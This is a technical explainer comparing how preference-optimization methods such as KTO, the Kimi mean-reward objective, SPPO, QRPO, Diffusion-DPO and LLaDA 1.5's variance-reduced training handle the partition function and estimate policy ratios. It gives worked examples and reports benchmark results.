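Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns from single outputs that carry only a label, good or bad. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the notation used here, the losses are

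loss for a good output = λ_G [1 − σ(h(y) − z)]

loss for a bad output = λ_B [1 − σ(z − h(y))]

where λ_G and λ_B set the importance of good and bad outputs. The reference point z is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers to the prompt.

The reference point z takes the place of the second response in a pair. σ(h(y) − z) is the Bradley-Terry probability that y beats an answer with an implicit reward of z, so each output is in effect compared with the policy's average answer. If we compute z exactly for each prompt, V(x) cancels, because every implicit reward contains −V(x) and so does their average. In the three-response example, the optimal policy has z = 0.323 at β = 1. C's implicit reward exceeds z by 0.973 − 0.323 = 0.650, which is also its reward of 2 minus the policy's average reward of 1.350.

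Computing z exactly would mean sampling new answers to every prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log policy ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. They use the same estimate for every example in the batch.

This estimate is biased because a KL divergence is an average over outputs sampled from the policy, and the estimate uses answers to other questions instead. If these mismatched answers were distributed like outputs of the reference policy, their expected log ratio could never be positive. In the example it would be −0.327, which the method replaces with zero, although the true KL divergence is 0.323. Using one estimate for the whole batch adds a second error, because V(x) differs between prompts. Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming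 a constant partition function for the whole batch.

A wrong reference point z changes the size of each update but not its direction. Training treats z as fixed, so it always pushes good outputs up and bad ones down. The size of the push is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u is how far a good output is above the reference point, or how far a bad one is below it. If z is too low, the push fades too early for a good output above the reference point and too late for a bad output below it.

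### DRO, RPO and KTO compared

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several scored responses each. They used T5 language models, with PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter one. They tuned β for KTO and used a default value for DRO. But DRO learned from the full scores, while KTO learned only whether each score was above the batch average, so the result reflects more than how each method handles Z. Having several responses per prompt probably also made V easier to learn than it would be from user logs, where most prompts appear once.

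Faye and colleagues trained six models on the same dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred RPO's answers to those of each alternative, in percent, with Qwen2.5-7B:

| RPO compared with | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.4 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| KTO | 90.7 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| DRO | 89.8 | 58.7 | 52.6 |

RPO's lead over the other methods on UltraFeedback is suspiciously uniform, which suggests that KTO and DRO did no better there than supervised fine-tuning. In the experiments of Richemond and colleagues, however, DRO beat the fine-tuned starting model about 80% of the time. Faye and colleagues used β = 1 for every method, although KTO had worked best at β = 5 in the earlier study, and DRO's policies drifted far from the reference. RPO's lead over DRO was much smaller on the two benchmarks from outside the training data. The judge compared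 answers to GSM8K's mathematics problems by preference, so those figures don't measure how many answers were correct.

RPO's estimate of the partition function doesn't seem to explain most of its success. Removing the estimate lowered the win rate over supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback from 89.4% to only 87.3%. Keeping a quarter of the responses lowered it to 85.8%. UltraFeedback normally has four responses per prompt, so this leaves about one, and with one response RPO's target no longer depends on the reward.

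## Replacing the partition function with a known quantity

A developer can replace V(x) with a number that is easier to get, instead of learning, estimating or cancelling it. Kimi model training uses the average reward, and the SPPO method uses one half. QRPO keeps V(x) in the formula but changes the rewards so that the exact value of V(x) is known in advance.

### The mean reward

The Kimi Team (2025), in *KIMI K1.5*, presented a multimodal model trained with reinforcement learning on a large scale. Its training objective, which the later Kimi K2 shares, is the regression on single outputs with the mean reward r̄(x) in place of V(x):

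loss = ½ [log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β]²

The reference policy here is the latest version of the model. It generates a batch of answers, the policy trains on them, and the updated policy becomes the reference for the next batch.

At the first update of each batch, every implicit reward is zero, so r̄ equals the group average d̄ in the variance loss. As the policy moves, d̄ changes but r̄ stays fixed. The variance loss therefore still has its minimum at π*, but the Kimi loss does not.

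Xu and colleagues, who call this method PMD-MEAN, worked out where. The mean reward is never higher than V, so the targets are too high. In the three-response example at β = 1, the target log policy ratios are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, and a policy that hit all three would have probabilities adding up to 1.39. The best that training can do is to miss each target by as little as possible while keeping the sum at one. If ρ is an output's policy ratio, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the solution satisfies

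log ρ + kρ = (r − r̄)/β

where k is a number, the same for every output of a prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under π*, by contrast, log ρ = (r − V)/β, so every output loses the same amount. Here an output loses an amount proportional to its own ratio, and the outputs that should rise most lose most. (Solving for ρ requires the Lambert W function, which is the inverse of w × e^w.) In the example k is 0.214 and the policy is 0.226, 0.322 and 0.452, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 for π*.

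The same policy is the exact solution of a different problem. Xu and colleagues prove that it maximises

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (kβ/2) χ²(π‖π_ref)

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (ρ − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs. Doubling a large ratio roughly quadruples its share of this penalty, but only a little more than doubles its share of the KL penalty. Chi-squared preference optimization, a variant of DPO, adds a similar penalty on purpose. In the Kimi objective it is a side effect of the approximation.

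### Pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct with probability p. With the exact V, the policy ratios are

correct: 1 / (p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β))

wrong: exp(−1/β) / (p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β))

With the mean reward, they are approximately

correct: [1 − (1 − p) exp(−p/β)] / p

wrong: exp(−p/β)

when β is much smaller than p. For a hard problem with p = 0.1, and β = 0.1, this approximation is rough, so the table uses the exact solution of the equation for ρ.

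| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact V (0.77) | × 10.0 | × 0.0005 | 99.96% |
| Mean reward (0.10) | × 7.5 | × 0.28 | 75% |

The main difference is that the ratio for wrong answers depends on exp(−p/β) instead of exp(−1/β), which the chi-squared penalty explains. As β shrinks, the KL penalty vanishes, but the coefficient of the chi-squared penalty approaches p(1 − p)/2. For a policy with success rate s, reward minus this penalty is s − (s − p)²/2. Near s = 1, moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones therefore increases this quantity at a rate of only p, rather than 1. At a success rate of 100%, the penalty is (1 − p)²/2, which is 0.405 for a problem with p = 0.1 but only 0.005 for one with p = 0.9. The penalty is therefore strong while the model is bad at a problem and weakens as the model improves.

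At β = 0.01, both versions would make nearly every answer correct, even for this hard problem. But the mean version multiplies a wrong answer's probability by about 0.00005, while the exact version multiplies it by about 4 × 10⁻⁴³.

### Why the error steadies training

The exact version requires the true V, but in practice developers estimate V from a few samples. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the estimate for each answer comes from the other 15. With p = 0.1, there is a 21% chance that none of those 15 is correct, and both methods then give a wrong answer a target log ratio of 0. If exactly one of the 15 is correct, the target at β = 0.1 drops to −7.3 with the estimated V and to −0.67 with the mean. At β = 0.01, the corresponding targets are −97 and −6.7. One correct sample can therefore determine whether training leaves wrong answers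 alone or suppresses them, and the change in the target is more than ten times as large with the estimated V.

The mean isn't more accurate for correct answers. At β = 0.1, its target is around 9, while the true log ratio under the exact solution is 2.3. But this error hardly varies between batches, and its effect is limited because probabilities must sum to one.

Xu and colleagues turn this into an error bound, with a threshold at about 1/p samples. With fewer samples, the estimated V has the much larger error. With many more, it can be the better choice because the samples contain enough correct answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could set β for each problem according to its success rate, but leave this for later work.

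Brantley and colleagues took a milder version of the same step by estimating V with a larger β than they used for training.

### The mathematics experiments

Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They made 16 updates from each batch of 512 problems, so most updates used answers from a slightly outdated policy. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, with 32 attempts per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for outdated samples at the level of whole answers.

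| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh samples | 18.5 | not run |
| Mean reward, best β | 19.6 | 44.0 |

The mean-reward method clearly beat GRPO on both models, but it only matched GSPO on the larger one. On the smaller one, it scored about the same as an ordinary policy gradient that sampled new answers before every update. Its scores there were 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, so a difference of one or two points is probably noise. Its practical advantage over the policy gradient is speed, because generating answers in large batches made training about four and a half times faster per token.

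The best test of the approximation itself is the comparison with the same regression using an estimated V, which was highly unstable on the 7-billion-parameter model and whose accuracy could collapse even at a much larger β. Xu and colleagues also recorded the lowest log policy ratios in each batch. These were less extreme with the mean reward and grew more extreme as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts.

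### One half, for win rates

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines an output's reward as the probability that a judge prefers it to an output of the current policy. This definition works even when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In each round, the current policy becomes the reference, and the exact update is the usual formula for π* with this win rate as the reward. The paper writes η for 1/β and calls it the learning rate, which sets how far the policy should move in one round.

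A win rate has a convenient property. When a policy plays against itself, every win for one output is a loss for another, so the average win rate is exactly one half. In the three-response example, A, B and C beat the reference policy's outputs with probabilities 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760, counting a meeting with an identical response as half a win. Weighted by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these average 0.5. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) puts this average in place of V, which means setting log Z to η/2:

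loss = [log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − η (win rate − ½)]²

Apart from a constant factor, this is the Kimi objective for a reward whose mean does not need to be estimated. With unlimited samples from the current policy, the result of Xu and colleagues therefore also applies to SPPO, whose updates then contain the same hidden chi-squared penalty.

Wu and colleagues discuss two extreme cases to decide when the constant is justified. In one, a coin flip has settled who wins between any two outputs. Over many opponents each output's win rate then approaches one half, and log Z approaches η/2. In the other, the outputs have a strict order and the better one always wins. The win rates then spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

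log Z = log [(exp(η) − 1)/η]

At η = 1 this is 0.54, close to one half. At η = 1,000, the value Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, it is 993, so V is 0.993 rather than 0.5. They chose η/2 because they were partly interested in inconsistent human preferences, and they note that a developer could tune the constant instead.

The coin-flip case is a weak justification, though. V equals the mean reward only if all outputs have the same reward, and a policy has nothing to learn when every output has a win rate of one half. If some outputs are better than others, the constant is too low, by an amount that depends on η. In the three-response example, V is 0.513 at η = 1, 0.62 at η = 10 and 0.758 at η = 1,000.

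The better argument is that V acts as a baseline, so an error in it doesn't change the average gradient when the outputs are sampled from the policy being trained. Wu and colleagues make this argument and add that a constant reduces the noise in the gradient only when it is close to the true V. SPPO samples outputs at the start of each round, so the argument holds only approximately once the policy has been updated. Their proof that the method approaches its goal also assumes the exact log Z and a value of η that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

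With η = 1,000, the constant mainly affects which outputs become more likely. Five responses in strict order have win rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, counting each response as tied with itself. With a baseline of one half, training raises the probabilities of the best two and lowers those of the worst two, whereas a baseline of 0.993 would lower all five, the best one least. Under SPPO, the target log ratio for the best response is 400, or a policy ratio of about 10¹⁷³. Training doesn't come near that ratio in practice.

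Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, estimated the win rates with a small preference model called PairRM, and trained on the best and worst responses, for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. Estimating the win rates from two responses instead of five gave 28.3%, so precise estimates weren't necessary. Repeated DPO with the same data and judge peaked at 24.2% in the second round and then fell to 22.3%, though a public model that another group trained with three rounds of DPO reached 26.4%. With SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. These comparisons test the whole loss rather than the choice of one half, because SPPO gives the winner and the loser separate targets, while DPO fixes only the gap between them.

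*S-SPPO* (2026) criticises a different part of the formula, the distance between the win rate and one half. It calls this distance uncalibrated and rescales it according to how similar in meaning the two responses are.

### Ranks instead of rewards

When outputs are strictly ordered, their win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives an exact formula for Z. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) creates this even spread by replacing an output's reward with its rank, the share of the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt whose reward is no higher. An output that matches or beats 90% of them has a rank of 0.9.

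If rewards vary continuously, the ranks of the reference policy's own outputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. A tenth of the outputs are in the top tenth by definition, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then an average over a uniform distribution:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

This is the strict-order formula from SPPO with β = 1/η. It contains neither the prompt nor the reward model, so one number serves for the whole dataset, and the regression on single outputs needs no second network and no cancelling. At β = 0.1, Z is 2,202.5 and V is 0.77. The target policy ratios are:

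| Rank among reference outputs | Target policy ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10 |

At β = 0.1, an output must score higher than about 77% of the reference policy's outputs for its target probability to exceed its reference probability, and even the best output's probability can rise only about tenfold. In general, the maximum increase is close to a factor of 1/β. At β = 0.01, the threshold is about 95% and the maximum increase is about a hundredfold. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the optimum as close to sampling 1/β + 1 answers and keeping the best, which is the best of 11 at β = 0.1.

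They checked the threshold on a dataset where the better answers had an average rank of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. Training at β = 0.1 made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, where even a rank of 0.91 is below the threshold, both became less likely.

### What the ranks cost

The formula for Z is exact, but the developer must now estimate the ranks. Before training, the reference policy writes n outputs for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the rank of a training output is the share of the n scores that it matches or beats. If the true rank is q, this estimate has a standard deviation of

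√[q(1 − q)/n]

which is at most 0.5/√n whatever the original rewards and β. The estimate is also right on average, unlike a sampled V, which tends to be too low. For common values of β, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards this noise is far smaller than the noise from estimating Z.

The sampling error in the estimated rank isn't negligible, because the loss compares the rank with β times a log ratio. At β = 0.1, with a true rank of 0.77 and 20 reference outputs, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.094. An error of one standard deviation changes the target policy ratio by a factor of 2.6. With three reference outputs, the factor is 11. A smaller β makes these factors larger.

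Matrenok and colleagues found that more reference outputs helped when the policy trained on the reference model's own answers. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one or three reference outputs were enough, since most of those answers rank near the top anyway. The reference outputs can also be used as training data, which offsets part of the compute needed to generate them.

The uniform formula fails when only a few rewards are possible. With pass-or-fail rewards and p = 0.1, a correct answer has a rank of 1, and a wrong answer has a rank of 0.9 because it ties with all the other wrong ones. Both are above 0.77, so at β = 0.1 the formula would tell training to make every answer more likely. The correct partition function is

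Z = p exp(1/β) + (1 − p) exp((1 − p)/β)

which gives V = 0.92. The success rate p is back in the formula, and the developer has to estimate it for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues recommend a sum of this kind when there are fewer than about ten possible rewards.

Even with the right Z, ranks are a poor choice here. They shrink the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to p, so at β = 0.1 the success rate on this problem would rise only from 10% to 23%. With the original rewards, the optimal policy at the same β is correct 99.96% of the time.

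Ranks also discard the size of the differences between rewards. In the three-response example, A, B and C have ranks of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The reward gaps were equal, but B's rank is further from A's than from C's because the spacing depends on how often the reference policy produces each response. If C's reward were 100 instead of 2, its rank would still be 1. This protects training from a reward model that occasionally gives far too high a score, but it hurts training if one answer really is far better than the rest.

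A developer can apply a function f to the ranks, and Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. A suitable f can make the rewards normally distributed, for example. But f imposes a shape the developer chose and doesn't recover the rewards' original sizes. If f is smooth, bounded and increasing, with a positive slope at the top, the choice of f hardly matters at small β once the developer rescales β to match, because the optimal policies converge.

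Ranks also become less informative as the policy improves. Once most of its answers score higher than nearly all of the old reference's outputs, those answers all rank close to 1. To fix this, the improved policy can become the new reference, with answers ranked against its outputs. If the rewards stayed the same, N such rounds at β would lead to the same policy as one round at β/N. But QRPO's ranks change whenever the reference does, so this equivalence is only a guide.

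### Chat and programming results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL on two models and two datasets, training 225 models with each method and choosing the best on separate validation data. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were, in percent:

| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
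| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was ahead on Llama and nearly level with SimPO on Mistral. Without length control, DPO beat QRPO on Mistral with both datasets (49.8% to 46.6% and 39.0% to 36.7%). On Llama with UltraFeedback, QRPO's win rate was 65.6% without length control and 49.8% with it, which suggests its answers were long. However, in an analysis of the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO or REBEL.

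The chat results are only weak evidence that an exact Z helps. QRPO's runs used β between 0.0003 and 0.003, where V is above 0.98, close to the maximum rank of 1. On Magpie-Air each prompt had a single reference output, so every rank was either 0 or 1. At β = 0.001, the target log ratio was 6.9 for an answer that beat the reference and −993 for one that lost. Training at such values lowers the probability of most answers in the data and relies on the network to move that probability to better ones. Matrenok and colleagues report that models trained this way improve quickly but can later degrade sharply, and they advise against such training for models that must handle many kinds of task.

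On the LeetCode problems, QRPO reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, DPO 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. Each problem had about 100 tests, so the rewards were close enough to continuous, and QRPO used 20 reference outputs per problem. QRPO's lead over DPO is modest, since the reported spreads were 1.0 and 1.4 points and the test set had only about 114 problems. Ranking the rewards did no obvious harm on this task, since REBEL, the only one of the four methods to use the size of the reward differences, finished third.

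### The three methods on one prompt

The substitutions are easiest to compare on a prompt whose rewards are already ranks, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the better output always wins, these ranks are also SPPO's win rates. The mean reward is one half, so the Kimi objective and SPPO coincide, and QRPO has the exact V. At β = 0.1, with unlimited samples from the reference policy, the best-fitting policies are:

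| | Kimi and SPPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number in place of V | 0.5 | 0.77 (exact) |
| Outputs that become more likely | top 39% | top 23% |
| Change for the best output | × 3.5 | × 10 |
| Change for the worst output | × 0.007 | × 0.0005 |

The methods differ on other prompts. The Kimi objective keeps the original rewards and changes the penalty. SPPO changes the penalty in the same way, and its estimate of V is a constant that needs no samples, but it has to use win rates as rewards. QRPO keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward, so its policy is optimal for ranks but may be far from optimal for the developer's original scores.

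The choice also depends on where the training outputs come from. Using the mean reward or one half is safest when the outputs are fresh samples from the current policy, because the errors then roughly average out. QRPO has no such error when the rewards are continuous, so it suits a fixed dataset better, as long as the developer can still sample from the reference policy to compute the ranks.

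## Diffusion models, whose output probabilities must be estimated

The methods so far differ in how they handle Z(x), but all of them need the log policy ratio. For a model that writes one token at a time, computing this ratio means adding up log-probabilities. Diffusion models, which make images, video and some text, produce an output by removing noise in many steps. They don't give the output's probability directly, so the ratio has to be estimated even when Z(x) cancels.

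### Many paths to one image

To train an image diffusion model, developers take a picture y and mix in random noise ε:

z_t = α_t y + σ_t ε

The numbers α_t and σ_t set the mixture, from a nearly clean picture at t = 1 to almost pure noise at t = T. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture and the prompt. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes T steps, typically 100 to 1,000. Each step is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on a slightly cleaner picture.

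The probability of a denoising path, from z_T to the finished picture, is the product of the probabilities of its steps. (For pictures these are probability densities, but the ratios work the same way.) Many paths can end in the same picture, so the picture's probability is the sum over all of them, which *PopAlign* (2024) calls infeasible to compute. A deterministic version of the sampler gives the probability of a single picture, but *FlowCPO* (2026) notes that solving its equation takes too much computation during training.

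### Diffusion-DPO, step by step

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) replaces the picture's probability with quantities that a developer can compute. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a full derivation, in which some steps are exact and others are bounds or approximations.

The derivation begins by giving a reward R to the whole path τ instead of the picture. The KL penalty then compares distributions over paths, and the optimum has the usual form:

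π*(τ|x) = π_ref(τ|x) exp(R(x,τ)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels exactly when two paths are compared. If the reward depends only on the finished picture, Z(x) and the optimal policy's probability of producing each picture are the same as before.

The dataset contains only finished pictures, so Diffusion-DPO scores a picture by averaging over the paths that could have led to it:

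score(y) = β × average of log [π(τ|x) / π_ref(τ|x)] over paths τ that π would take to y

This average equals the picture's implicit reward plus β times a KL divergence, which measures how differently the two models reach the same picture. The divergence is zero at the optimum if the reward depends only on the picture. During training it can be positive, which makes the average higher than the implicit reward.

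Sampling the paths by which a model would have reached a given picture is also impractical. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished picture and treats the resulting sequence as the path. This approximation in effect replaces each model's log-probability for the picture with a lower bound, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the log ratio, so the estimated ratio can be too high or too low.

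The log ratio of a path is exactly the sum of the log ratios of its steps if both models start from the same distribution of pure noise. To avoid computing all T steps, training samples one step at random and multiplies its log ratio by T. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss over random steps is an upper bound on the loss for the full sum (Jensen's inequality).

Finally, because each step is a normal distribution, its average log ratio is a number w_t times a difference in squared errors. This is exact if both models use the same fixed variance. Let g be the reference model's squared error in predicting the noise minus the trained model's, so a positive g means the trained model predicts better. The loss is then

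loss = −log σ(β T w_t [g(y_w) − g(y_l)])

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes that, in practice, developers often treat w_t as a constant, which is another approximation.

Suppose β T w_t is 5,000. If training lowers the error on the winner from 0.1000 to 0.0999 and raises the error on the loser from 0.1200 to 0.1201, the margin is 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1, and the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is 0.73.

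The final loss isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original one, because adding noise to the finished picture is an approximation, though published derivations often keep the "≤" sign through to the end. The textbook's last formula also omits the logistic function, and therefore the weight that makes DPO's updates smaller for pairs the model already ranks correctly.

*FlowCPO* describes a version of the loss for flow-matching models, which learn a velocity that turns noise into a picture. This version uses errors in the velocity. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), another variant, D3PO, samples noisy pictures from the model's own generation process instead of adding noise to the finished picture.

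### Language models that fill in masked text

A masked diffusion model starts with every token of an answer hidden and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. If it reveals one token at a time in random order, the probability of an answer is the average, over all orders, of the probability of generating it in that order. A 500-token answer has about 10¹¹³⁴ orders.

Take the two-token answer "Not today" again, with invented probabilities:

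| | "Not" first | "today" first | Exact probability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Trained policy | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.196 |

The exact probability is the average of the output's probabilities under the two orders, and the bound is the average of their logs. The true log policy ratio is 1.05, but the difference between the bounds is 1.13.

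Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put these bounds directly into the DPO loss. They argue that the gap between bound and probability is negligible for a well-trained model. In the example, the gap would vanish in a perfectly trained model, because both orders would give the same product. But preference training also pushes the loser's bound down, and the bound can fall much further than the probability itself. If training cut the reference policy's 0.04 to 0.0004, the bound would fall tenfold while the true probability fell by only 28%. *GDSD* (2026) finds that in reinforcement learning, the bias from such bounds can make training collapse.

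### Why noise biases the loss

The bound is itself an average over too many maskings to compute, so developers estimate it by hiding a random set of tokens and asking the model to fill them in. For an answer of L tokens with l of them hidden,

estimate = (L/l) × sum of log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, given the visible ones

with l drawn evenly from 1 to L. For the reference policy and "Not today", the estimate is −3.91 if both tokens are hidden, −1.39 if only "today" is hidden and −1.83 if only "Not" is. The weighted average is −2.76, the log of 0.063, so the estimate is right on average.

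The loss estimate is biased because it applies −log σ to a noisy margin. Suppose the true margin is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The true loss is 0.31, but the average of the two noisy losses is 0.68. The weight on the pair also rises from 0.27 to an average of 0.39, so training updates the model too strongly on a pair it already ranks correctly. Adding more pairs to the dataset reduces the variance of the total loss but not this bias.

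Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimated margin, averaged over pairs. It is also at most an eighth of the margin's variance, because the curvature of −log σ never exceeds 1/4. Reducing the noise in the margin therefore reduces both the bias and the variance of the loss.

### LLaDA 1.5's sampling choices

Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), makes three choices. The first is simply to use more masked copies of each answer, eight by default.

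The second is to give every copy its own masking level, meaning its own share of hidden tokens. With m levels and k copies at each, the variance of an estimated bound is

A/m + B/(mk)

where A is the variance between levels and B the average variance within a level. For a fixed total of mk copies, the second term doesn't change and the first is smallest when k = 1.

The third choice is to use the same masks for the trained and reference policies, so that much of the noise cancels when we subtract one bound from the other. In the example, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 1.48 with one independently drawn mask for each policy, and 0.44 with a shared mask. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, but statisticians usually call it common random numbers. Image Diffusion-DPO similarly evaluates both models on the same noisy image, and *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion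 Language Models* (2026) also reuses masks this way.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model, on 350,000 preference pairs, which they had selected with a reward model. They then varied the sampling:

| Masked copies per answer | Shared masks | Variance of margin | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
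| 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one level | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at four levels | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at eight levels | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, at four levels | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

The model with eight masked copies is LLaDA 1.5. It outperformed LLaDA on all nine benchmarks tested, though its MATH score rose only from 42.2 to 42.6. On GSM8K, most of the gain came from better sampling. On Arena-Hard, which tests chat quality, a single masked copy gave 3.5 points of the 4.3-point gain, so most of that gain came from preference training.

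Performance depends less on variance than the theory might suggest. Separate masks raised the variance about a thousandfold, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score was its highest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. Preference training with eight copies takes about eight times as much compute as with one, but Zhu and colleagues put the total at under 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

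More samples make the estimate of the bound less noisy but don't bring the bound closer to the true probability. Averaging the probabilities of several orders before taking the log gives a tighter bound. In the example, averaging both orders gives exactly 0.07. For a long answer, this averaging takes a lot of compute because each order requires a separate run of the network for every token.

### Methods that avoid the output's probability

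When a diffusion model has just generated a picture, the developer knows which path it took and can compute the probability of every step. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses these step probabilities with a reward model instead of pairs. It applies the variance loss for scored outputs to each denoising step, with a small network to predict the mean. However, the normaliser of a step depends on the noisy picture, while the network in the printed formula takes only the step number as input. Subtracting the mean therefore removes the normaliser exactly only if it is the same for all noisy pictures at that step.

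Ou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximise HPSv2, a model of human preferences. Its score rose from 0.237 to 0.282 with their best variant and to 0.268 with GRPO. But a measure of the pictures' variety fell from 0.439 to 0.292 with their variant and to 0.322 with GRPO, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. Ou and colleagues see this as a sign that both methods exploit flaws in the reward model.

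Exact step probabilities don't necessarily make training more efficient. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that methods based on the lower bound, with a deterministic sampler, reach a target score in far fewer GPU hours than a method based on whole paths.

For masked diffusion models of text, *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) proposes LFPO, which trains the model's token predictions directly instead of estimating the answer's probability. LFPO scored 9.9 points higher than the base models on GSM8K and 7.0 points higher on MATH, and it had higher average scores than AGRPO, the strongest likelihood-based method in the comparison. LFPO learns from rewards, so these results don't show how a likelihood-free loss would work with preference pairs.

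### Video and the partition function of each state

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, treat a video as a sequence of frames and apply the argument of token-level DPO, with frames in place of tokens. The state s is the prompt plus the frames so far, and the action a is the next frame. Each state has its own partition function, so

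Q(s,a) = β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z(s)

The value of the state is the average of Q over the reference policy's choices, and it contains the same β log Z(s). The advantage, Q minus this value, therefore has no partition function:

advantage = β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + β KL(π_ref‖π*) at state s

The advantages over a video sum to its total reward minus the value of the prompt. This value is the same for both videos and cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, so the probability that a judge prefers the first video is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Each sum contains the KL terms as well as the log ratio of the whole video.

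The result requires the model to generate frames one after another, and the previous state and the chosen frame must fully determine each new state. The two videos must share a prompt, no reward can follow the last frame, and later rewards must not be discounted. A developer also needs the probability of each frame and the KL divergence at each state.

CogVideoX, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained, doesn't meet the first condition because it denoises all the frames of a clip together. Denoising steps are sequential, though, and *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) applies the same identity between rewards and advantages to these steps before using Jensen's inequality.

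The loss that Cheng and colleagues print for training is also much simpler than the theorem. It is the denoising loss on the winner minus that on the loser, plus a fine-tuning loss on the winner, with no KL terms and no logistic function. The winners were real videos and the losers were edited copies, for example with the frames reversed, shuffled or blurred. Thirty people rated the results from 1 to 5:

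| Model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX 2B | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| Fine-tuned on real videos | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| With edited videos as losers | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

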